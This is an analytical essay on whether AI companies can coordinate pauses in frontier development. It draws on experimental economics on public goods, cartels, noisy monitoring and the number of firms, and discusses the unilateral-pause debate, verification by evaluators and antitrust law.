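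Published safety research fits Varian's model fairly well, because a company that can use a rival's results has less reason to fund its own. A slowdown might fit it too, because if one company's restraint makes a disaster less likely, a rival could decide that it is safe to go faster. But Fernández Domingos and Han found weak evidence that players in their race took more risks when they were behind. If that is right, a front-runner that waits might lead its rivals to take fewer risks. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among AI companies.

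### The dispute over stopping alone

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as the view that companies that take AI risk seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI on their own.

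1. The best outcome is a pause that every company and government joins, but it probably won't happen.
2. Without one, survival depends largely on the careful companies being ahead when AI becomes dangerous, so that they can spend their lead on making it safe.
3. A careful company that stops alone gives up its lead, while the careless ones continue.
4. Stopping alone therefore ruins the fallback, and it makes a joint pause less likely as well.

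In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the fallback in more detail. The careful companies race to widen their lead, then agree to pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They work on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander ranks a pause among these companies as his second choice, after a pause by everyone. He compares stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering, or to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

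In November, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, one leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps all capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If no one else pauses, it resumes training.

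#### Whether a joint pause is out of reach

Alexander treats a joint pause as unlikely, and Irving's plan is partly a way to make one more likely. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. It can then work with other companies and governments to adapt that definition.

Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is easier to get. It would commit a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors support Irving's doubt, since the company concedes that it often won't be able to tell which of its conditions apply.

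#### Whether safety depends on a lead

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that precautions take money and time, which only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. He argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The post has a sponsor in the AI industry, though Decker says the sponsorship does not affect his views.

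Buterin rejects the fallback itself. Its supporters mean well, but he thinks their plan amounts to the same thing as that of people who openly want to dominate, which is to accelerate because they are the good guys. Pace makes a similar point about a safety company that starts building its own doomsday device because it considers its staff more upstanding. The objection matters for leadership as well as ethics, because if several companies each believe they are the careful one, then by Alexander's reasoning all of them should keep going, and none sets an example of restraint.

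Mowshowitz agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a joint pause may well fail and that many of the good outcomes would then come from the fallback. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally to help even the fallback, though extreme forms might hurt it.

#### What a limited pause risks

Step 3 of Alexander's argument is much weaker against a temporary pause. In a repeated Zurich game where nobody is contributing, a player who puts in all 20 tokens for one trial round loses 12 tokens. If the others then contribute fully, the player gains 12 tokens in every later round, and if they don't, the player stops. With *m* rounds left after the trial, the trial is worth making if the chance that the others follow is above 1/*m*, which is 10 percent when ten rounds remain. If followers give only 79 percent as much as the leader, the required chance rises to 17 percent.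 Alexander argues against a different case, in which a player contributes for all 11 rounds with no followers and loses 132 tokens.

The threat to resume also means that a selfish rival can exploit the pause only until the trial ends, rather than indefinitely. After that, the rival must choose between everyone holding back and everyone racing, and it may prefer that everyone hold back.

Leading by example is riskier in the AI race than in the game. A trial pause has to last long enough for rivals to notice it, decide whether to follow and show that they have stopped. The leading companies are only months apart, so the one that paused could permanently lose its position in that time. It would also have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and Irving says companies handle such evidence badly. A fixed end date would help if training resumed automatically unless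 rivals had let outside evaluators confirm that they had stopped. But a rival that would rather race could wait for the date to pass. And if a well-publicized trial failed, companies that had been willing to cooperate would expect even less of each other.

Irving's argument is stronger for a short pause, and Alexander's for an open-ended one. For pauses of intermediate length, the answer depends on how likely rivals are to follow, and neither Irving nor Alexander has evidence that settles how likely that is.

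### Anthropic's delay as an example to follow

Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining is the closest thing so far to a leader's contribution, but it may have slowed AI very little. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of the delay and of two waiting periods before a company uses a new model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted the first, which lasts 14 days, as an experiment, and Amodei wants the second, which lasts 60 to 90 days, to be required by law.

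| Measure | Median estimate of the effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining, with other research continuing | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, if kept up while AI development accelerates | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months later and 3.5–5 months later, respectively |

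These figures come from a model of future AI progress and have a wide range of uncertainty. The group also thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. But the number is small because Anthropic put off one stage of training while the rest of its research went on. If a complete six-week halt counted as 20 tokens, this delay would be worth between 1 and 1.5. A rival that matched it as closely as followers match leaders in the laboratory would add about two days.

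A delay can cost a company a lot and still achieve little, but followers may care more about the cost than about what the delay achieves. Yu and Kocher cite experiments in which leaders had little influence when setting a good example cost them nothing or earned them a large reward. Readers who suspected that Anthropic would have moved its chips to other work anyway were therefore questioning the delay's value as an example, as well as the company's sincerity.

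OpenAI's essay calling for limits on superintelligence came out on the same day that Amodei disclosed the delay, but it does not fit the pattern in the experiments, where a follower sees what the leader gave and then gives something up. Altman and Brockman proposed what all companies should do, and OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing it. They also had little time to react to the delay, unless they had heard about it in private. If the order of events were enough to identify a leader, that leader would be OpenAI, which had paused training twice before Anthropic's delay began.

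The evidence would be stronger if a rival learned of Anthropic's delay and then slowed down to its own disadvantage, with no incident or chip shortage to explain it. It would be stronger still if the rival's delay varied with Anthropic's. For example, OpenAI might adopt a 14-day wait of its own and extend it to 60 days only after Anthropic had done so. Seeing this would be close to observing two rows of a contribution table.

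The rival's later behavior could help show why it followed Anthropic. If it was reciprocating, it should speed up again when Anthropic does. If Anthropic's caution convinced it that the danger was greater than it had thought, it should stay slow even if Anthropic speeds up. If it mainly wanted to please recruits and customers, it would copy the waiting period, which it can announce, and do less about anything outsiders can't see.

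## Cooperation when others' actions are seen imperfectly

A company cannot follow a rival's example, or keep a promise to match it, without knowing what the rival did. In most public goods experiments, players see exactly what the others contributed. Economists call it imperfect monitoring when players see only a noisy signal of what others did. The noise can take three forms.

- Everyone sees the same unreliable signal. Firms in a cartel all see the market price, which drops when one of them secretly sells more but also when demand is weak.
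- Each player receives a private signal, and the signals differ. One AI company may hear from a new recruit that a rival is training a large model, while another company hears nothing. They may then disagree about whether anyone has cheated.
- A player makes a mistake in carrying out a choice. Everyone sees the result but not the intention. A developer that promised to stay below a capability limit might overshoot it because nobody can predict exactly how capable a new model will be.

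### How often an honest rival looks like a cheat

Suppose a company judges each rival correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the rival is honest or cheating. With five honest rivals, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of judging all five correctly and a 41 percent chance of wrongly suspecting at least one. If it checks every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 88 percent.

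An alarm is also weaker evidence than the checks' 90 percent accuracy suggests, especially when few companies cheat. If 10 of 100 rivals cheat, the checks flag 9 of the cheats and 9 of the 90 honest companies, so only half the alarms are correct. If 2 of the 100 cheat, about 16 percent of alarms are correct.

A second check makes flags much more reliable. Of the 18 companies flagged in the first example, about 8 cheats and 1 honest company would be flagged again, so a company flagged twice is cheating about 90 percent of the time. But this holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. If both rely on the same wrong estimate of a rival's chip purchases, the second check adds no information.

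### Why a cartel may retaliate when nobody has cheated

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others sell. In their solution, as Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) summarize it in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, firms hold back output as long as the price stays above a threshold. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then start holding back again.

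In this model, the threat of a price war stops firms from cheating, so a low price can only mean weak demand, and every firm knows this. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each could secretly sell more and blame weak demand.

The payoffs of the Zurich game show how long retaliation has to last. Cheating for one round gains a player 12 tokens, and each round without cooperation costs everyone 12. Suppose bad news arrives with probability *q* when everyone is honest and *p* when one player cheats, and that the group then stops cooperating for *T* rounds. If players care about later rounds as much as the current one, honesty pays when

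(*p* − *q*) × *T* / (1 + *qT*) ≥ 1.

| Bad news when all are honest | Bad news when one cheats | Shortest retaliation that deters cheating | Share of rounds lost to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2 rounds | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 4 rounds | 29% |
| 30% | 90% | 4 rounds | 55% |
| 30% | 50% | No length is enough | – |

Even in the best case here, an entirely honest group spends a sixth of its time not cooperating. Unlike firms after a price war, AI developers could not go back to where they were, because the capabilities they built while racing would remain and one of them might have taken a decisive lead.

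Real cartels fit the theory only partly. Aoyagi and Fréchette cite Glenn Ellison's 1994 analysis of an 1880s American railroad cartel, which found that the railroads together acted almost like a monopoly and that specific events set off price wars. But it also found that the threat of these wars was too weak to deter cheating, and that some railroads secretly cut prices.

### How much noise cooperation can survive

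Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the effect of a noisy public signal with 240 students at Ohio State University. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma that had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. Both players saw the same number instead of each other's choices. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, with a random error whose size the researchers varied.

When one player defected, the number was below 18 half the time. The second column of the table gives the chance of a number below 18 when both had cooperated. The last two columns compare the students' gain from cooperation with the most that selfish players could gain from it in theory.

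| Noise | Low number although both cooperated | Share of possible gain achieved | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Low | 7% | 77% | 95% |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 49% |
| High | 41% | 47% | 0% |
| No signal at all | – | 27% | 0% |
| New partner every round, choices visible | – | 42% | 0% |

Noise reduced cooperation, but more gradually than the theory predicts. With medium noise, the students did better than selfish players could have. With high noise, there was no statistically significant difference between their results and those of students who met a new partner every round. Cooperation rose with experience in the three least noisy versions and fell in the others.

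The medium-noise result is encouraging for AI developers, who often have equally poor evidence about each other's actions. But each student had only one partner, so a player who had cooperated knew whom to suspect. In a group of six companies, a sign that somebody is racing does not show which company it is.

People can also sustain cooperation when they receive only private signals of each other's actions. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared accurate information, a noisy public signal and noisy private signals, and found that people sustained cooperation in all three cases. They used more complex and more lenient strategies when the information was noisy.

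Two older experiments that Aoyagi and Fréchette review suggest that late information is still useful. Feinberg and Snyder occasionally falsified the payoffs that players saw, and players colluded less when the researchers did not tell them afterwards. Cason and Khan found no significant difference in contributions to a public good between players who learned others' actions promptly and those who learned them after a delay. Developers might therefore cooperate based on accurate reports that arrive some months late, though no player in these games could gain a permanent lead during the delay.

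Noisy payoffs can hinder cooperation even when players see each other's choices perfectly. Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that noise substantially slowed people in learning to cooperate, and *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) also found that it inhibits cooperation. The payoff from restraint in AI is very noisy, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

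### Giving a partner the benefit of the doubt

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If two players both follow it and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the cycle.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people play when they can't tell whether a partner meant to defect. They had 384 people play prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner a larger amount. In the main versions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's. Even if both players always meant to cooperate, at least one would appear to defect in about 23 percent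 of rounds.

The researchers distinguished leniency, which means continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after retaliating. The table covers the version where cooperating gave the partner 8 points.

| Choices reversed | Cooperation overall | Players who were lenient | Players who forgave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
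| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

The last two columns show how often players were lenient or forgiving when they had the chance. A few mistakes did not measurably reduce cooperation, because people made allowances for them. Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether leniency was profitable by simulating each strategy against the mix participants seemed to be using, with one choice in eight reversed.

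| Strategy | Average points per game when cooperating gives the partner 8 | When it gives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.0 | 2.4 |
| Always cooperate | 28.1 | −1.3 |
| Defect forever after any defection | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Always defect | 21.0 | 3.7 |

Of the strategies people used, retaliating only after a second defection earned the most when cooperation was valuable, and retaliating permanently after a single defection earned much less. Constant defection did best when cooperation was barely worthwhile, and leniency lowered earnings.

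Leniency can also be exploited. A player whose partner always overlooks a single defection gains by defecting every other round. In the 8-point version, defecting in the first round and playing leniently afterwards would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, but nobody seems to have tried it. A company with analysts and a lot at stake is more likely to find such a strategy than a volunteer in a 90-minute session.

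People who gave more money away in a separate task were no more lenient than others, so the researchers attribute leniency to strategy rather than kindness. This strengthens the comparison with companies, which may have the same strategic reasons to be patient. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records a successful replication of the result by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

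People most need to know whether a defection was deliberate. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber ran a further experiment that kept the random reversals but let players see what their partners had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise, and most players responded only to their partners' intentions.

### Punishing on false evidence

Punishment can sustain contributions to a public good when it falls on the right people. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), Ambrus and Greiner examined what happens when some of the evidence about who contributed is false. In Sydney, 339 students played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a student contributed all 20 tokens or none, and every member received half of each token in the pool. If all three contributed, each earned 30 tokens, and if none did, each earned 20. In the noisy groups, 10 percent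 of contributions appeared on the other players' screens as "no contribution".

Under standard punishment, a student paid one token to take three from someone else. Under severe punishment, a student paid one token to take six, with no limit on the loss in a round.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, noisy records | Earnings, noisy records |
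|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Standard | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Severe | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With noisy records, standard punishment more than doubled contributions, but students earned less than they did without it (19.1 versus 22.0). That difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison of group averages, though standard punishment clearly did worse than severe punishment. Students assigned more than twice as many points under standard punishment when records were noisy as when they were accurate, and they kept doing so throughout the 50 rounds. With accurate records, severe punishment almost disappeared after the first few rounds because nearly everyone contributed.

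Ambrus and Greiner found two reasons for the losses. Students who were punished even though they had contributed were less likely to contribute in the next round. Punishment also had less effect on real free riders, perhaps because they expected a false record might cost them money even if they contributed.

When group members contribute more often, a larger share of the "no contribution" records are false. Based on average contributions, about 8 percent of these records were false under standard punishment, compared with about 29 percent under severe punishment, where students contributed far more often.

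Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni independently reached a similar conclusion in 2010. They varied the amount of noise in shorter games and found that punishment can leave a group worse off, according to Ambrus and Greiner. Other researchers cited by Ambrus and Greiner found that punishment helps less when players don't know how much money the others have to give. Developers likewise cannot easily tell how much computing power a rival could have used for training but didn't.

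Weak penalties on doubtful evidence look like the worst combination. For AI companies, that would mean repeated public accusations that make an innocent rival lose staff and customers but don't deter a guilty one. Much harsher penalties worked better in Sydney, but a company that can expect to be punished by mistake has good reason not to agree to them.

### What AI companies can see of one another

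Product launches are public, but training runs and the use of new models inside a company are largely hidden. A company can therefore look restrained while training in secret. Real restraint may also go unrecognized, because a late model could equally be the result of a failed training run or a shortage of computing power like the one Siddiqui reported at OpenAI in September.

Partial pauses are hard to interpret even when a company announces them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that for two weeks in the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller training jobs continued. A rival that wanted to match the pause would have to know how large the smaller jobs were and what OpenAI learned from them.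 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the company had not published a full technical account of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could not judge how strong its reasons for stopping were.

OpenAI has made the same complaint about its own position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's November 30 argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would let each lab decide when to stop for safety with a clearer idea of what its rivals must do. OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores over time to help establish a common measure.

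Common rules would reduce honest misunderstandings about what counts as holding back, but a company could still break them without its rivals knowing. A published score can also give rivals an incomplete picture if the company chooses which models to score.

### What evaluators and auditors could reveal

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would have access like an employee's. They could see whether a large training run was under way and whether promised safeguards existed, and they could read the discussions behind a delay. The experiment by Rand and Fudenberg suggests that access to such discussions would be especially valuable, because it would help evaluators tell a deliberate breach from an accident, and deliberate restraint from a technical problem.

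But rivals learn what evaluators find only if someone tells them. Under the White House accord, outside auditors answer to the company's own board. Mascellino writes that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings might let them question one another, but the accord doesn't require them to share audit results. Unless evaluators can publish their findings or share them with the other companies, they do little to help a rival decide whether to keep holding back.

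Evaluators could be useful without revealing trade secrets by publishing a short verdict that the company kept its commitment, that it broke it, or that the evidence was unclear. If the same organization examined every company by the same method, all of them would see one public signal. If each company hired its own evaluator and kept the results private, they would again have differing private signals. But if a single organization's method were mistaken, it would mislead everyone at once.

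Evaluators would still be unable to verify everything. They might miss a project that managers hid from them, or one in another company's data center. Internal plans would help them judge whether a company would have trained a larger model without its promise, but they could not be certain. They could report only what a company had done so far, so a clean report in March would not rule out a secret training run in April.

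In August, according to Fortune, Pachocki told reporters that developers should start work on tools that would let companies and countries coordinate their pace. A month later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. Incident reports could explain an alarming event before rivals misread it, but companies have an incentive to leave out incidents that nobody else would discover.

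### How quickly a conditional pledge should lapse

A developer that promises to hold back only while its rivals do must decide how much evidence of cheating it needs before it stops holding back. Requiring too little risks restarting the race over a false alarm, while requiring too much gives a cheating rival a head start. The table shows both risks for a company with five rivals, again assuming that each check is right 90 percent of the time and that errors are independent.

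| The pledge lapses after | Chance that it lapses within a year though all five rivals are honest | Minimum head start for a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| One failed quarterly check | 88% | 3 months |
| Two failed quarterly checks in a row | 13% | 6 months |
| One failed monthly check | Over 99% | 1 month |
| Two failed monthly checks in a row | 40% | 2 months |
| Three failed monthly checks in a row | 4% | 3 months |

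The head starts assume that cheating begins just after a check. Waiting for three monthly failures is far safer than acting on one quarterly failure, even though both rules can end the pledge after three months. The monthly rule catches a persistent cheat at three months 73 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the quarterly rule.

The advantage depends on each month bringing new evidence. An error about a hidden project may persist for months, in which case checking more often mostly repeats it. Fast reactions normally support collusion because a cheat has less time to profit. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, found that this benefit disappeared in a market game where players saw only a noisy price. Developers would probably gain more from better evidence than from faster retaliation.

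The experiments therefore support a pledge that stays in force after the first sign of a rival's lapse. That sign could lead to an inspection and a request for an explanation, and only a second, independent finding would release the company from its pledge. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 already requires the company to confirm a rival's lapse before responding.

A pledge could also lapse in stages. After a confirmed breach, a company might resume smaller training runs but keep its largest one on hold, which would be easier to reverse if the finding turned out to be wrong. The terms should include the steps a rival must take to restore the agreement. In the simulations, when cooperation was valuable, players who abandoned it forever after one defection earned about a fifth less than patient players.

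The companies could count failures over a longer period, not only failures in a row, to stop a rival from cheating every other month. The pledge would then lapse by mistake more often, so they would also need more accurate checks.

Leniency is safe only while a short period of cheating cannot decide the race. The leading companies are a few months apart, so even a three-month head start could be too much if one of them were close to a permanent lead. At that stage, a promised response to a breach would come too late. Developers would need evaluators who could confirm that a dangerous run had not begun, and would have to give them access before anyone had reason for suspicion.

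## How the number of firms changes cooperation

Extra rivals cause more false alarms, but they can also make cooperation less worthwhile even when everyone can see what the others do. Most of the evidence comes from experimental oligopolies, in which people act as competing firms and choose prices or quantities over repeated rounds. Firms cooperate by holding back, which means charging more or producing less than a competitive firm would. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms have no explicit agreement. It harms customers, so governments try to prevent it, but the firms face much the same problem as AI developers who would all like to slow down.

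### Why numbers matter in theory

Suppose four firms produce identical goods at no cost, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all four charge the maximum price, they share a profit of 100 and earn 25 each per round. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost the whole 100 for one round, but the others then compete on price forever and nobody earns anything. If *δ* is the weight a firm puts on the next round, keeping the maximum price is worth 25 / (1 − *δ*) and undercutting is worth 100, so keeping the maximum price pays when *δ* is at least 0.75. With *n* firms, the threshold is (*n* − 1) / *n*. Fonseca and Normann (2012) derive it in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*.

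Defecting pays less when firms choose quantities and the price falls steadily as total output rises. With the same joint profit of 100, one of four firms that expands alone earns 39 instead of 25, then 16 per round once all of them compete. In general, if a firm earns *C* by colluding, *D* in the round when it defects and *N* afterwards, colluding pays when

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

For quantity competition with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, this becomes (*n* + 1)² / (*n*² + 6*n* + 1).

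| Firms | Minimum *δ*, price competition | Minimum *δ*, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In both kinds of market, adding firms reduces each firm's share of the joint profit faster than it reduces what a defector can earn. The effect is much stronger in price competition, where a defector takes everything no matter how many rivals it has.

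### Two are few and four are many

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had students play 25 rounds of quantity competition in fixed groups of two to five firms, without talking. On a scale where 0 is the price selfish firms would reach in a single round and 100 is the price a monopoly would charge, markets with two firms averaged 40. The average was 3 with three firms, 7 with four and −11 with five, meaning that groups of five competed even harder than selfish firms would.

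Earlier experiments had not shown that three firms collude more than four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the existing studies with two new experiments involving 368 people. They found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four, whether firms set prices or quantities.

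However, the level of collusion varies widely between experiments. When students in Karlsruhe set prices for goods that were similar but not identical, markets with two, three and four equal firms scored about 83, 61 and 43 on the same scale. Some restraint is therefore possible even with four firms. The more generous students did not collude more, which suggests that collusion, like leniency in noisy games, was driven by strategy rather than kindness.

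Very long games increase cooperation more in small groups than in larger ones. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran a quantity game for 1,200 rounds. Players competed hard for the first 50 rounds, as in earlier studies, but pairs later became almost fully collusive and groups of three moved substantially toward collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found the same for pairs, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

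### Talk helps most in the middle

Fonseca and Normann tested how communication changes the effect of the number of firms on cooperation. They had 168 students at the University of Exeter set prices for identical goods in fixed groups of two, four, six or eight firms. In the main version, the groups played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 in which they could exchange non-binding typed messages for a minute before each round. The table shows the average lowest price, which was the price customers paid, out of a maximum of 100.

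| Firms | Silent | With talk | Gain from talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 43 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65 | 63 |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | 54 |

Each phase lasted at least 20 rounds, after which there was a five-in-six chance of each further round. In theory, selfish firms could therefore sustain collusion in groups of up to six, but not in groups of eight. In practice, groups of four and six failed to collude without talking, and groups of eight partly succeeded when they talked. The theory describes when collusion can last, but not how a group reaches it. Four people apparently need to discuss a high price to reach it, although two can get there gradually without talking.

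With only six markets of each size, it is uncertain exactly where the gain from talk peaks. The difference in gains between two and four firms was borderline significant, and Fonseca and Normann warn against treating four as special. In a later experiment on quantity competition, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) found that the number of firms no longer had a significant effect once firms could talk. The gain from talk kept rising from two firms to six, though more slowly.

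Larger groups also found it harder to keep their agreements. With four firms, periods in which everyone charged the maximum lasted 16 rounds on average, but with eight they lasted fewer than four. Broken agreements were hard to repair even when firms could talk. Once the price in an eight-firm market had dropped below 99, it had a 1 percent chance of returning to 100 in the next round, compared with 19 percent in a two-firm market.

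Talking could help firms cooperate even after they stopped talking. Some four-firm groups talked in the first phase and played in silence in the second. Their second-phase prices averaged 67, compared with 6 in groups that had never talked. Extra practice does not explain the difference, because groups that stayed silent throughout still averaged only about 6 in their second phase. But after the talking ended, prices varied widely between groups and drifted downwards.

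### Why larger groups can still share a public good

Public goods experiments do not show the same steady decline. In 1988, Isaac and Walker found that people contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four when the larger group also meant a smaller return on each token. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) reports that the difference disappeared when they kept the return constant. Isaac, Walker and Williams later found that groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as much as small groups with the same return.

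The payoffs help explain the contrast. In the repeated Zurich game, full contribution can last among selfish players when

*δ* ≥ (1 − *a*) / (*a* × (*n* − 1)),

which gives the same 0.5 as before for four players and a return of 0.4. If the group grows to ten and each token still returns 0.4 to everyone, the threshold falls to 0.17, because a defector now has nine people's contributions to lose. If ten people instead have to divide a pool that grows by the same 60 percent as before, each token returns only 0.16 and the threshold rises to 0.58. An extra player makes cooperation harder when the benefit has to be divided, as profits do.

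Hanaki and Masiliūnas applied the same idea to oligopoly. They designed quantity games in which each firm faced the same incentives whether there were two, three or four firms, by making its price depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total. The number of firms then had no effect on average output or profit. In ordinary games with the same kind of participants, two firms colluded more than four, as usual. The number of firms may therefore affect collusion mainly by changing each firm's incentives, at least when players cannot talk.

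AI development combines the two cases. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits every developer, however many there are. But if the danger comes from the whole industry, each company contributes less to it when there are ten companies than when there are four, so a pause by one company achieves less. Developers also compete for a commercial prize that they must divide or that goes to a single winner. An extra developer should therefore weaken restraint, though by less than the oligopoly results alone would suggest.

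### Unequal firms

The formulas above assume that firms are equal. Suppose three firms charge the same high price but have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market. Any of them could take the whole market by undercutting the others, so a firm with share *s* keeps its price high only if *δ* is at least 1 − *s*. The smallest firm needs a *δ* of 0.8, the same as with five equal firms, while the largest needs only 0.5. The agreement would be more stable if the largest firm gave up some customers to the smallest, but it may not want to.

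The Karlsruhe experiments also included price-setting markets in which one firm had a better product, so that it would earn 50 percent more than each rival under ordinary competition. With three firms, profits covered 61 percent of the distance from competition to full collusion when the firms were equal, but only 32 percent when one was stronger. With four firms, the figure fell from 39 to 21 percent. Making one firm stronger reduced collusion about as much as adding a third firm to a market of two. Strong and weak firms showed similar restraint, so the drop can't clearly be attributed to the weaker firms.

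AI developers differ in computing power, revenue and how close they are to the most capable systems, and the form of an agreement determines which of them has most reason to object. A pause that stops everyone where they are preserves the leader's advantage, and a company in fourth place may want compensation for giving up its chance to catch up. A common limit on capability has the opposite effect, because the leader has to stop first while the others continue until they reach it. Cartels can deal with such disputes by reallocating customers or money. Developers would find that harder, and payments between competitors would add to their legal problems.

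### Which AI developers count

The number of developers that matter to a joint slowdown depends on how long it lasts, because a developer matters if it could exploit the others' restraint before the slowdown ends. A company a year behind the leaders poses little threat to a six-week pause, but it could overtake them during a two-year one. The four leading American companies may therefore be enough for a short pause but not for a long one.

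The minimum values of *δ* show roughly how much harder extra participants would make cooperation. For the earlier example of a race with a 50 percent chance of ending within any given year, the table shows the longest rivals could take to respond to a defection before holding back stops being worthwhile.

| Developers | If a small lead wins everything (as in price competition) | If rivals keep part of the market (as in quantity competition) |
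|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 11 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 7 months |

The figures don't account for a defector's ability to end the race sooner, but they suggest that the number of firms matters most when developers expect a decisive lead. In that case, adding two Chinese companies to four American ones would cut the time available to detect and respond to a breach from five months to about three, and the Chinese companies might be the hardest to inspect.

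Leaving Chinese developers out may be worse, since one of them could then take the lead. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause reflect this concern. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as wanting "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop on the same terms and verify that the others have stopped.

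Each extra company is also one more that could defect. If one defection ends the pause, and each company has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the pause survives 81 percent of the time with two companies, 66 percent with four and 53 percent with six.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, also make cooperation harder because outsiders can keep improving a model after its developer has stopped. Alaga and Schuett note in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer cannot restrict access to a model it has already released this way, so they propose that companies in a pausing scheme not release their most capable models openly. A single release by an open-weight developer outside the scheme could create many new competitors, although only those with enough computing power could improve the model much.

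### When agreeing to pause may be illegal

Two developers might be able to hold back just by watching each other. The experiments suggest that four or six would gain more from talking than two would, but competition law makes talking risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits and harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

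Felstead argues that the risk depends on how developers design the pause. Alaga and Schuett had proposed that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company and its rivals all stop work on similar models until they have made them safe. They described four versions of this pause.

| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
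| Companies formally agree to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger a pause for all | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts its rivals |
| The law requires companies to test and pause | Largely absent, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

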